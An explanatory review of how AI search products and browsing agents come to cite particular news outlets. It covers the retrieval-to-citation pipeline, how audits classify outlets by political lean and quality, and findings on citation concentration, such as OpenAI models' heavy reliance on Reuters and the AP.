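# Which news sources and viewpoints AI search and browsing agents select and cite

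## How an AI answer comes to cite a news outlet

An AI search product retrieves web pages while the user waits, writes a prose answer from them, and links to some of them. ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's ordinary results) all work this way. Such products typically combine a large language model, which writes the text, with a web search engine, according to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025). Users therefore read the model's account of the pages, whereas an ordinary search engine gives them a ranked list of pages to read themselves.

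The simplest design searches once and then writes its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with systems in which the model decides when, where and how to search, and searches again if the first results are inadequate. A browsing agent is one such system. It writes its own searches, opens pages over several steps and decides when it has read enough. Search products may also run several rounds of searches for a hard question, so the boundary between them and browsing agents is loose.

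An outlet is a news publisher, which researchers usually identify by its web domain, such as nytimes.com for The New York Times. A retrieved source is any page that a search returns to the model, whether or not the reader sees it. A citation is a link that the answer includes as support. If a model retrieves thirty pages and cites four, someone who looks only at the answer sees just those four.

### How many people get news this way

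Few people deliberately use AI chatbots for news so far. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% of people between 2025 and 2026, and that 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. The figures come from the yearly digital news report (2026) of the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, for which the polling company YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. The trade publication Press Gazette pointed out that use for news did not rise in Britain and the United States.

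Surveys by Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, show a different trend in the United States. Pew's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that 2% of adults got news from chatbots "often" and 7% "sometimes" in 2025. The 2026 figures are 3% and 12%, or 15% together, according to *Опрос* (2026), an account of Pew's data by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. This second-hand account probably draws on the survey of 5,166 adults in late August 2026 described in Atske's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026). The level at least looks plausible, since a survey of 1,690 adults by the polling firm Verasight, *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), found 4% often and 15% sometimes. Differences in wording may explain part of the disagreement over the trend, because someone who "sometimes" gets news from a chatbot need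 not do so every week.

All of these figures leave out the far larger number of people who come across an AI answer while looking for something else. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises a nine-country survey in which 57% of respondents had seen or used an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the past week. Agents are still rare by comparison, since 67% had not used one that week and 14% had used one for a real task. *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 1% of US adults named chatbots as their main source for the results of the November midterms, against 29% for television. Another 14% named search engines, and some of them will have read an AI summary there, which the chatbot figure leaves out.

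The choice of outlets matters more when readers stop at the answer, and many seem to. In *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Lieb (2025) found that Google users who saw an AI summary in March 2025 clicked through to other websites less often than users who did not. In the Reuters Institute's survey of 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. That is roughly half of the 9% who use chatbots for news, and people may overstate such habits. For the rest, the outlets that the model read shape what they know about an event, though they have not seen the reporting itself. Media scholars call this power of selection gatekeeping, a term they first applied to human editors. Of those who use chatbots for news, 33% also ask them how reliable a news source is.

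### From the question to the link

Suppose that in October 2026 a voter in Ohio asks an AI chatbot where the two candidates for governor stand on property taxes. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information that month, and that most of them had asked about candidates or issues, as this voter does.

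A browsing agent decides for itself whether to search the web. If it answers from memory, it retrieves nothing, so no outlet can be selected. The team that builds the service around the model can override this decision, for example by forcing a search whenever a question mentions an election, or can withhold the AI answer altogether. According to the Reuters Institute, Google turns off AI Overviews for certain queries about breaking or developing stories and shows a row of original articles instead, though broader questions about the same events can still produce a summary. The same newspaper may therefore appear as a headline to one reader and as part of a summary to another, depending on how each phrased the question.

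**Writing the queries.** The model turns the voter's question into search terms, which may differ from the voter's own words. It might search for "Ohio governor candidates property tax plan", or add "AP" or "fact check", and each version will bring up different outlets. A small-town paper with a headline about a school levy may match none of them. The model chooses the terms within whatever instructions the product team has given it. Researchers have traced such queries for Senate races. The user also has some influence. Yang cites earlier work on ordinary search engines in which people's queries differed in political orientation and the results differed accordingly.

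An AI product sends its search queries to an index, a stored catalogue of web pages with software that ranks them. The index belongs to a search provider, which may be the AI company or another firm that sells access to it. Classical ranking methods score a page by how well its words match the query and by how other pages link to it. Scoring by links tends to help large outlets, which many sites link to. The model won't receive an outlet's page from the search if the index lacks it, or if the page ranks twentieth and the provider returns only ten. The search provider can therefore skew which outlets an AI product cites, even if the model doesn't add to the skew. News content can also reach the model through contracts. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ trust in local and national news organizations increases* mentions one such deal, between Anthropic and the Associated Press for election coverage.

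**Opening the pages.** A search result is often just a title, an address and a few lines of text. To get the rest, the product's software has to fetch the page, and the publisher can restrict this with a paywall or a crawler block, which tells an AI company's software to stay away or stops it by technical means. If a Columbus newspaper does this, the search result may show that the paper interviewed both candidates, but the model may be unable to read what they said. It may then use a free site's rewrite of the interview and cite that instead. A block can also keep the newspaper out of the search index, in which case the search never returns the page and there is no failed fetch to notice.

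**Choosing what to read.** The product team limits how much an agent reads because a model can take in only so much text at a time and every page adds time and expense. The agent picks which results to open within those limits. If the first page it opens gives both candidates' positions, it may never open the fourth, however good that page is. A model that leans towards familiar names would favor them here, as well as in its queries. A product that searches once and feeds all the results to the model gives it less choice, though the model can still neglect some of what it receives. Lin and colleagues observe that language models often fail to make full use of the evidence they are given.

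The model writes the answer, and either the model or separate software in the product links sentences to pages. An outlet can supply the key fact and get no link, or get a link for something it never reported. Yang's review of earlier audits has examples of such faults. Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai studied Microsoft Copilot in the run-up to Taiwan's 2024 presidential election and found that many citations of professional news outlets misattributed or misreported the content, and that links from Bing were often broken. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked 21 expert users to compare AI search with ordinary search, the experts' complaints included claims with no citation. The presence or absence of a citation is therefore weak evidence of whether the model relied on a page.

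### Where the model's habits come from

Training influences the steps that the model controls. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. In the process, it learns to associate the names of outlets with who quotes them, on which subjects and with how much respect.

Post-training then turns that predictor into a model that follows instructions and can operate a search tool. Developers give the model examples to imitate, train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, or let it practise tasks. Lin and colleagues describe post-training that affects whether a model searches, how it words its queries, which tools or bodies of knowledge it consults, and how it uses the results.

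Reinforcement learning scores a model's practice attempts and adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored well. The score is called the reward, and it might be one point for a correct final answer and none for a wrong one. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same question, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. An attempt includes the model's searches and the pages it opens, so rewarding only the answer can still change which outlets the model visits.

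### Why the list of links does not reveal the cause

Two hypothetical outlets, A and B, cover Ohio politics equally well, but over 100 answers an AI product cites A 30 times and B 10 times. The invented numbers below show three ways B could end up with 10 citations.

| | Search returns it | Model opens it | Answer cites it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet A | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Outlet B, if the index ranks it low | 20 | 20 | 10 |
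| Outlet B, if it blocks most fetches | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Outlet B, if the model reads it but seldom links to it | 60 | 60 | 10 |

A reader of the answers sees only the last column. The search provider is responsible in one case, B's publisher in another, and the model or the software that attaches the links in the last. If B is conservative and A is liberal, all three cases produce the same political skew in the citations. A log of queries, results and fetches would fill in the other columns, but it would not always show who is responsible, because the model's wording of a query affects what the search returns. For example, B could rank low because the model keeps including A's name in its queries.

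The same difficulty arises with real data. Yang examined more than 366,000 citations, about 9% of them to news, that 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google produced between March and May 2025. He compared the models' news citations by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two models cite outlets in the same proportions and 0 when they have no outlet in common. Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. This pattern would be expected if each company relied on its own index, but also if each post-trained its models in its own way or had its own contracts with publishers.

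Researchers can learn more by building part of the chain themselves. Jaidka and Furniturewala, whose audit Yang also describes, connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a news API, a service that lets a program request articles directly. This gave them better control over where the articles came from, but their results apply to the system they built, which may not behave like the ChatGPT that the voter in Ohio is using.

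## How audits count and classify cited news sources

To measure whether AI products favour certain outlets, researchers have to decide whose questions to use, how to access the product, which websites to count as news and how to place those websites on a political scale. These decisions can change the findings even when the AI products' answers are the same. Yang's audit differs on nearly all of them from another large audit of the same year, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which compared six AI search products with Google and Bing.

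### Whose questions an audit uses

Yang's data come from AI Search Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models side by side and can vote for the better one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues gathered 24,069 conversations there between 18 March and 8 May 2025 (*Search Arena*, 2025). Yang extracted 366,087 citations from the answers. These link to 83,533 domains, and 32,865 of the citations go to news outlets.

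These data are especially valuable because people asked what they wanted to know. Most earlier audits used questions written by researchers. Li and Sinnamon, for example, asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity 48 questions of public interest.

People who visit a website to compare AI models are an unrepresentative sample of news readers. Miroyan and colleagues report that 18.7% of the 11,650 users were in the United States and 9.9% in Russia, and that 58% of the prompts were in English. The largest topics among the English prompts were technology comparisons (22%), market analysis (12%) and entertainment characters (11%). Few prompts were about politics. Yang's measurements of the cited outlets' political lean therefore come mostly from questions about subjects like gadgets and share prices.

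Zhang and colleagues compiled their own set of 55,936 queries. They collected trending US search terms from Google and X every day from 16 July to 10 August 2025, then added the related questions that Google displays for those terms. Another 2,281 of the queries were controversial questions from Quora. Related questions from ordinary Google search make up 68% of the set, so it depends heavily on Google's selection of what people ask. Every product received the same queries, so differences between products can't come from differences in the questions. On the Arena website, each question reached only two models, and the team added some models later than others. Yang has to correct for this statistically, using the question's topic, the user's country and similar variables.

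Neither set is built around political news, so an auditor studying election coverage usually has to write their own questions. The wording of those questions influences which outlets come up.

### The product or the programming interface

An API (programming interface) lets other companies' software send questions to a model. Miroyan and colleagues queried every model through an API, mostly with default settings, and they warn that OpenAI's search API differs from the search feature in ChatGPT. The same limitation applies to Yang's results for OpenAI. ChatGPT might use a different index, different instructions to the model or different rules about when to search.

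Zhang and colleagues tested the public websites with software that operates a browser as a visitor would. They used private browsing so that earlier searches would not influence the results. ChatGPT required an account, so they turned off its memory, and they pressed the search button in ChatGPT and Perplexity. Their figures therefore describe a user with no history who, in those two products, explicitly asks for a web search. Testing the websites shows more closely what the public sees than testing an API does, but it is harder to repeat because Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot do not publish exact version numbers, and a company can change its website at any time.

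Results from the two routes match on at least one point, since both audits found that OpenAI's systems cited Reuters and the Associated Press unusually often. This gives some reason to trust results from the API, though not for outlets cited less often.

### Shares of what

"Reuters receives 20% of citations" could mean 20% of all links, 20% of links to news outlets, or something like 20% of answers mentioning Reuters. The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between companies. The figures below are calculated from Yang's counts for each model.

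| Models from | Answers | Citations per answer | News as a share of citations | News citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22,476 | 1.8 | 19.1% | 0.34 |
| Google | 14,464 | 4.7 | 7.9% | 0.37 |
| Perplexity | 27,588 | 9.3 | 7.7% | 0.72 |

OpenAI's models had the highest share of news among their citations, more than twice the share for Perplexity's models. But Perplexity's models gave about twice as many news links per answer as OpenAI's, because they gave many more links of every kind. Perplexity accounts for 60% of all news citations in the dataset, so any figure that pools the three companies mainly reflects Perplexity.

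Even careful authors can be unclear about which total a percentage refers to. Yang writes that Reuters received 22.8% "of all citations" from OpenAI's models, but news as a whole received only 19.1% of them. The 22.8% must be a share of news citations, so Reuters received a little over 4% of all citations.

Citation shares also leave out answers that cite nothing. Zhang and colleagues found no cited website in 82% of answers from xAI's chatbot Grok and 38% of those from Google's Gemini. An outlet could therefore receive half of Grok's citations and still not be cited in more than four fifths of its answers. Audits must also decide how to count repeated links to the same page. Zhang and colleagues count a page once per answer, however many sentences link to it, so an article that supports a whole answer counts the same as one that supports a single date.

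### Which websites count as news

Yang matched domains against a large list compiled from commercial ratings, media directories and academic datasets, and found 1,795 news domains in the data. Miroyan and colleagues analysed the same conversations with a list of about 60 domains, which includes the national papers and broadcasters but almost no local ones. They would therefore classify a link to a small-town newspaper as "other". Yang also counts Healthline, a health advice site, and Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, as news.

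Domains also do not always match outlets. India's *Economic Times* publishes on indiatimes.com, which also carries other titles, but Yang's tables list economictimes.com as a separate source. The tables therefore split one newspaper across two entries, one of which also includes other newspapers. Portals such as yahoo.com cause a similar problem because much of their content comes from other publishers. If a model links to a Reuters report on Yahoo, a count by domain attributes the report to Yahoo.

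### Lean scores from audiences

To give each outlet a place between left and right, researchers can look at who shares it or ask people to judge what it publishes. Yang used audience scores from a project that he also led. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts with American voter records and recorded which websites the account holders linked to between May 2011 and April 2022. The score for a website is

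$$P = \frac{r/R - d/D}{r/R + d/D}$$

where *r* is the number of Republicans who shared the website, *R* is the number of Republicans who shared any website, and *d* and *D* are the same numbers for Democrats. Independents do not enter into it. A website that only Democrats shared scores −1, and one that only Republicans shared scores +1.

Yang's audit classifies an outlet as "center" if its score is between −0.33 and +0.33. A website shared by 2% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats would score (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or +0.33, so an outlet gets this label unless one party's users are at least about twice as likely as the other's to share it. CNN scores −0.132, which means that Democrats were about 1.3 times as likely as Republicans to share it. With a cutoff of 0.1, the audit would have classified CNN as left.

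The centre is also wide because the score counts each person once per website, so a single link in eleven years counts the same as a thousand. That probably pulls the biggest outlets towards zero, since people of both parties will link to them sooner or later. Retweets and quotes count as shares, even when someone passes on a CNN story to complain about it. Yang and colleagues report that scores based on the number of shares correlate highly with these. But a high correlation means that the outlets stay in much the same order, and an outlet can keep its rank and still cross a fixed cutoff.

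A score of zero also does not mean neutral, as Yang and colleagues point out. The average Democrat in their panel shared 74.9 different domains and the average Republican 54.5, and the formula does not adjust for this difference. A website whose reach among Democrats and Republicans had the same ratio would score about −0.16. A slightly negative score may therefore reflect only that Democrats link to more websites.

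The advantage of the method is that it covers far more domains than any team of human raters. It scores over 129,000 domains, which account for 98.6% of the news citations in Yang's audit.

### Lean scores from raters

AllSides, an American company, labels outlets on a five-step scale from left to right. It combines reviews by editors and panels with consumer surveys and public feedback (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024, *LLMs Left, right, and center*). Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news sources, looks at the positions an outlet takes on issues such as abortion, taxes and immigration. These methods assess content directly, which sharing data can't do, but they depend on the raters' judgment and on which outlets they have rated. MBFC has rated more right-wing than left-wing websites because its users tend to request ratings of right-leaning ones.

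Rating services also disagree with each other. Hernandes and Corsi note that MBFC puts *The Economist* in the centre, while AllSides and a third service, Ad Fontes Media, put it slightly to the left.

Audience scores and raters' labels mostly put outlets in a similar order. Yang and colleagues report that audience scores have a rank correlation of 0.74 with AllSides ratings across 189 domains and 0.77 with MBFC ratings across 2,986, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation with scores based on Facebook audiences is higher, at 0.94, so who shares an outlet and how raters judge it seem to be somewhat different things.

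The share of citations that an audit classes as left-leaning depends on where its scale ends the centre. Yang's audit classes *The New York Times*, CNN and *The Guardian* as centre, but Hernandes and Corsi found that AllSides, MBFC and Ad Fontes all place *The New York Times* at centre-left. In a hypothetical set of 100 news citations, 30 go to *The New York Times*, 60 to outlets that every scale puts in the centre and 10 to outlets that every scale puts on the left. The left's share is 10% on Yang's scale, but 40% if centre-left counts as left.

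Neither kind of scale works well for outlets outside the United States. Yang's tables label sina.com.cn, a Chinese web portal, and rbc.ru, a Russian business news site, as left-leaning. The label means only that the few American voters on Twitter who linked to these sites were disproportionately Democrats. It doesn't measure where the sites stand in Chinese or Russian politics, where the American terms barely apply. *El País*, *Le Monde* and *The Hindu* are labeled left-leaning on the same basis. The dataset includes many users abroad, and Sina and RBC together supply about 12% of the news citations that Yang counts as left-leaning for Perplexity's models. Audits could easily improve on this by removing foreign-language outlets before measuring lean, or by reporting them separately.

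Zhang and colleagues took their lean scores from MBFC and had the opposite problem, low coverage. MBFC had ratings for only 29% of the domains that ChatGPT cited and 9% of those from Bing. About half of the ratings were labels without numbers, so the researchers used the average score for each label. They also scored every website that MBFC rates, including Wikipedia, which accounts for nearly a third of all the occurrences they scored. Their figures for political lean therefore partly reflect an encyclopedia and aren't directly comparable with Yang's, which describe news.

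### Quality scores and their gaps

Quality ratings concern an outlet's reliability. NewsGuard, a company that sells such ratings, applies nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. It gives up to 100 points and treats a site with fewer than 60 as unreliable, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. On MBFC's 10-point scale for factual reporting, higher scores mean lower quality, and a score of 7 or more marks a site as low in quality. Zhang and colleagues therefore inverted the scale before plotting it.

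Yang's audit used scores from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023), which merged NewsGuard, MBFC and several other lists into a single number between 0 and 1 for 11,520 websites. The merging method was principal component analysis, which finds the one dimension that captures most of what the lists have in common. Yang calls a score above 0.5 high quality. Agreement between such rating services varies widely by pair, with Hernandes and Corsi giving rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.90.

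The merged list covers 71.5% of Yang's news domains and 80.8% of the news citations. The missing outlets are often foreign or specialised, such as the Chinese portal 163.com, the Spanish sports paper *AS* and the film site Screen Rant. Yang reports that high-quality outlets make up 96.2% of the sources for OpenAI's models, 92.2% for Google's and 89.7% for Perplexity's. These must be shares of rated citations only, because nearly a fifth of news citations have no rating. The average across the three companies is about 92%. Including the unrated outlets would lower it to about 74% if they were all poor and raise it to 93% if they were all good. The true figure is probably closer to 93%, because a missing rating often means that English-speaking raters have not looked at the site, but the data do not establish this.

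### The Gini index

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of citations that goes to the top outlets, say the top 20. Audits often add the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. For *U* outlets that share *T* citations, of which outlet *i* has $x_i$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{U\,T}$$

The formula adds up the difference in citations for every pair of outlets and scales the total. The result is 0 if all outlets have the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one outlet among many has nearly all of them.

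Suppose four outlets receive 70, 20, 5 and 5 citations. The differences between the outlets in each pair are 50, 65, 65, 15, 15 and 0, and they add up to 210. With four outlets and 100 citations, the denominator is 4 × 100 = 400, so the index is 210/400 = 0.525.

If the product also cites four small outlets once each, readers see a slightly wider range of sources, and the top two outlets' share falls from 90% to 86.5%. The Gini index still rises to 0.714, because it now includes four more outlets with only one citation each. A product can therefore score as more concentrated than its rivals just because it sometimes cites small outlets that they never do.

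Yang finds a higher Gini index for Perplexity's models (0.77) than for Google's (0.69), even though Google's top 20 outlets take a larger share of citations. The two indexes aren't directly comparable because each covers only the news domains that the company's own models cited, 1,430 for Perplexity and 881 for Google. One remedy is to use the same list for both and enter a zero for each outlet that a company's models never cited. Over all 1,795 news domains, Google's index is higher, at about 0.85 compared with 0.82 for Perplexity. An audit that reports a Gini index should always give the number of outlets it covers, and preferably the top outlets' share as well.

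A small number of citations also tends to lower the index, because a product that has given only a few hundred links has had little chance to cite any outlet repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues calculated the index over all cited domains, not just news, and tested the differences between products by bootstrapping. They drew queries at random from their own set, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the index 1,000 times to see how much it varied by chance. Grok and Gemini were significantly less concentrated than Google and Bing. But Grok had supplied 62,420 citations and Copilot more than a million, and resampling queries doesn't correct for that gap. The researchers suspect that the low citation counts of Grok and Gemini explain part of the result.

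## How few outlets receive most citations, and which they are

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's models gave more than half of their news citations to five outlets. Yang found that Reuters received 22.8% and the Associated Press 12.2%. Models from Google and Perplexity spread their citations much more widely. The percentages below are shares of each company's news citations, not of all its links.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
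|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited | Reuters, 22.8% | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | BBC, 3.2% |
| Second | Associated Press, 12.2% | Forbes, 2.5% | Yahoo, 2.7% |
| Third | Financial Times, 7.0% | Al Jazeera, 2.5% | 163.com, 2.0% |
| Fourth | Axios, 6.7% | CBS News, 2.0% | Sohu, 2.0% |
| Fifth | Time, 3.9% | Associated Press, 2.0% | New York Times, 1.7% |
| Top 20 together | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| News outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
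| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

OpenAI's top 20 make up less than 3% of the outlets that its models cited, but they took two thirds of the citations.

Perplexity's Gini index is higher than Google's, even though its top 20 outlets received a smaller share of citations, because its models also cited hundreds more outlets, many of them only once or twice. When the index is calculated over all 1,795 news outlets in the data instead, OpenAI's is the highest at about 0.93, followed by Google's and then Perplexity's, the same order as the top-20 shares.

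The most-cited outlets also differ among the three companies. Reuters received only 1.5% of the news citations from Perplexity's models and less than 1% from Google's, where it was outside the top 20. Google's top 20 includes four Indian domains (indiatimes.com, *Hindustan Times*, *Mint* and *The Hindu*) that together received 7.4%. Two Chinese portals are in Perplexity's top four, probably because some users asked questions in Chinese. The mix of users is a less convincing explanation for Google's Indian outlets, since people on the Arena website did not choose which company's models answered them.

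Yang's similarity scores were at least 0.82 between models from the same company, so a reader who switches between those models will mostly see the same outlets. Scores between companies were at most 0.58. OpenAI's models differed most, averaging less than 0.33 against Google's and Perplexity's, which averaged about 0.53 against each other. The measure gives most weight to the outlets with the largest shares of citations, so OpenAI's low scores largely reflect its heavy use of Reuters and the Associated Press.

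### The number of links per answer

Part of the difference between companies could come from how many links their models give. Suppose two products use the same search index, which over 100 questions ranks Reuters first 25 times and in the top ten 60 times. If one product cites only the first result, Reuters gets 25 of its 100 links, or 25%. If the other cites all ten, Reuters gets 60 of its 1,000 links, or 6%, even though neither product favors Reuters. In Yang's data, OpenAI's models gave 1.8 citations per answer and Perplexity's gave 9.3, so this effect may explain some of OpenAI's concentration.

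Giving few links per answer is probably not the whole explanation for concentration, because ChatGPT's public website gives many links and still concentrates them. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment to the websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT cited 14.7 pages per answer, about twice as many as Gemini or Perplexity, and drew on the most domains (3,964). Its citations were also the most concentrated, with a Gini index of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for Gemini, 0.56 for Perplexity and 0.49 for Copilot. But a product that gives more links has more chances to cite the same domains again, which may account for part of ChatGPT's higher index.

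These figures cover every kind of website, and the questions were often general, such as which foods contain all the essential amino acids. The 25 most cited domains took 23.8% of all citations. A third of those citations went to government sites and 15% to Wikipedia, and hardly any of the 25 domains were news outlets. A news outlet can therefore have a large share of a product's news citations and still be a minor source overall.

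### Models from 2026

A test of newer models again found that OpenAI had the narrowest range of sources. For *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots between 2023 and 2025, mostly about money, health, security and moral or religious matters. Fewer than 200 concerned politics. The researchers sent the questions through each company's API, with web search switched on, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. They counted the websites that the models retrieved, whether or not the answers cited them. The table gives the results for the 1,162 questions that have a short factual answer.

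| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites retrieved, counting repeats | 3,023 | 8,221 | 11,201 |
| Different domains | 802 | 4,950 | 5,844 |
| Evenness | 0.867 | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| Rated sources with high credibility | 77.0% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| Factual accuracy of answers | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.852 |

GPT-5.4 made far fewer retrievals than Claude or Gemini, so it would have found fewer domains anyway. But it also retrieved the same domains more often, averaging 3.8 retrievals per domain, compared with 1.9 for Claude and 1.7 for Gemini. If all three models had drawn on the web equally broadly, GPT-5.4 should have repeated domains least because it made the fewest retrievals.

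The evenness score is Pielou's *J*, which ecologists use to describe how evenly a habitat's animals divide among species. For domains it is

$$J = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log D}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of retrievals that go to domain *i* and *D* is the number of different domains. It equals 1 if every domain has the same share. The scores in the table look close together, but they are easier to compare after a conversion. Raising *D* to the power *J* gives the number of equally used domains that would produce the same spread. That number is about 330 for GPT-5.4, 2,240 for Gemini and 2,370 for Claude.

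GPT-5.4 also retrieved the largest share of highly credible sources, and only 0.3% of its rated sources had low credibility, compared with 2.1% for Gemini and 2.5% for Claude. Its lead in highly credible sources was smaller on the 1,915 questions that called for analysis or advice (75.8%, compared with 71.7% for Claude and 70.1% for Gemini). Ceron and colleagues took the ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which, judging by their counts, covered only 7% to 22% of what each model retrieved.

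In Yang's data from a year earlier, OpenAI's models also had the most concentrated citations and were the most likely to cite highly rated outlets. However, both audits used OpenAI's API. The ChatGPT website cited far more pages per answer in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit than OpenAI's models did in Yang's, and it may also rely on different outlets.

### Public broadcasters and Welt in Germany

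A German study suggests that the outlets a product cites most also depend on the country and the type of question. Agora Digitale Transformation, a Berlin think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity for the day's news on domestic politics, foreign affairs, business, climate and migration, with links to the sources. It used 675 prompts on five consecutive working days in early May 2026. The reported totals are approximate. *How AI Chooses Its News Sources*, a summary by the communications agency Fink & Fuchs, gives 4,811 citations and 554 domains, but its figures for the five products add up to only about 4,570 citations. *KI-Chatbots und Nachrichten*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson, gives "more than 4,500" citations and 544 domains. Nearly half of the domains appeared only once.

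German public broadcasters ran the most cited sites in four AI systems. Tagesschau.de, ARD's news site, led in AI Overviews and Perplexity, ZDFheute.de in Claude, and Deutschlandfunk.de in Gemini. Fink & Fuchs suggest that these sites benefit from their reputation and from having no paywall. The prompts probably helped too, since a request for the latest developments in foreign affairs suits a large general newsroom better than a specialist or local one.

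ChatGPT was the exception. It cited Welt.de, a site owned by the publisher Axel Springer, more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined, according to Neuhann's article *Blackbox KI-Sprachmodelle*. The article was written for ZDF, one of the broadcasters in the count. Agora's researchers suspect that ChatGPT cites Welt.de so often because of Springer's contract with OpenAI, but OpenAI denies this. Welt.de was the most cited outlet in the study, with 382 citations.

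An earlier commercial count by Bernstein Analytics also put public broadcasters near the top, but not Welt.de. It covered 3,750 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI Mode in the last quarter of 2025. Tagesschau.de, Spiegel.de, Zeit.de and Deutschlandfunk.de led the ranking, while Welt.de had dropped five places to eleventh, according to *Die KI-Chatbots werden links*, an article in the right-wing weekly Junge Freiheit. This count deserves less weight than Agora's because it comes from a vendor and was reported by a partisan newspaper. It also combines five products, so an outlet with a very strong position in ChatGPT alone could still rank low.

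A product's leading outlet can also depend on whether researchers use its website or its API. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a German study by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues in which Welt.de and Bild.de, both Springer sites, together made up about 13% of the references on ChatGPT's website but only 2% through the API.

Perplexity's models cited the widest range of news outlets in Yang's data, but in Agora's study Perplexity cited the fewest domains of the five products, with 117 in 930 citations. ChatGPT cited 120 in 777 and AI Overviews 258 in 1,261. Arena users had asked Perplexity's models about subjects as varied as share prices and cartoon characters, while Agora repeated similar requests for news on five topics. The range of sources a product cites therefore depends partly on the questions, and a ranking of products from one audit may not hold in another.

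### Is this more concentrated than ordinary search?

News results in ordinary search engines are also concentrated. Yang cites two audits, one of Google by Trielli and Diakopoulos and one of Google News by Fischer, Jaidka and Lelkes, that found a fairly small number of popular outlets dominated the results. In later work, Trielli and Diakopoulos found that this held regardless of who was searching and whether Google personalised the results. An AI product that uses an ordinary search engine's index would show some of this concentration even if its model chose pages at random from the results.

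The evidence does not establish that AI search in general concentrates news citations on fewer outlets than ordinary search engines do. Testing this would require sending the same questions to both and counting only news. Yang had no ordinary search results for the Arena questions. Zhang and colleagues compared the two across websites of every kind and found Grok and Gemini less concentrated than Google and Bing, though low citation counts may explain part of that result. OpenAI's models are the most likely to be more concentrated than ordinary search, since one news agency supplies more than a fifth of their news links and few search rankings would favor one outlet that heavily, but this is a guess without a direct comparison.

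### Whether a short list serves readers

Concentrating citations on a few outlets may be good for readers if those outlets are reliable. Reuters and the Associated Press send their own reporters to events, and many smaller outlets reprint or rewrite their reports, so a link to the agency often leads to the original report. Lower-ranked results can also be of lower quality. In the audit by Jaidka and Furniturewala that Yang describes, an AI search tool returned more low-quality material than Google News did, and the gap was among the widest on the deeper pages of results.

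AI-generated pages are another reason to be wary of rarely cited sites. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the text of 19,154 pages that the four products had cited through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. It classified about 16% of the pages as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The 25 most cited domains received almost a quarter of all citations but contained only 2.9% of these likely AI-generated pages. The rest were spread across the many sites that the products rarely cite, and two thirds of the domains with any such page had just one.

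ChatGPT, whose citations were the most concentrated, also had the lowest reported share of AI-generated pages among those it cited, at 7.3%, compared with 9.4% for Perplexity, 14.7% for Gemini and 27.8% for Copilot. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because its denominator appears to include pages whose text the researchers could not collect. If they could read the same proportion of ChatGPT's pages as of the whole set, its share would be about 10%, slightly above Perplexity's but still far below Copilot's.

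The overall 16% may also be an underestimate, because Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. It made no mistakes on 200 texts by human authors. The detector checks only how a text was produced, and an AI-generated page can still be accurate. Some of the flagged pages came from established news publishers, including *The Times of India* and *The Economic Times*, so avoiding obscure sites would not remove all of them.

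More credible sources did not lead to more accurate answers in a test by Ceron and colleagues, which weakens the case for a short list. Gemini retrieved the smallest share of highly credible sources for factual questions but gave the most accurate answers, scoring 0.916 against 0.896 for GPT-5.4. Search barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy, which was 0.890 without it. This is only modest evidence, because the models differ in many other ways and an automated checker measured accuracy by splitting each answer into claims and looking for evidence through Google.

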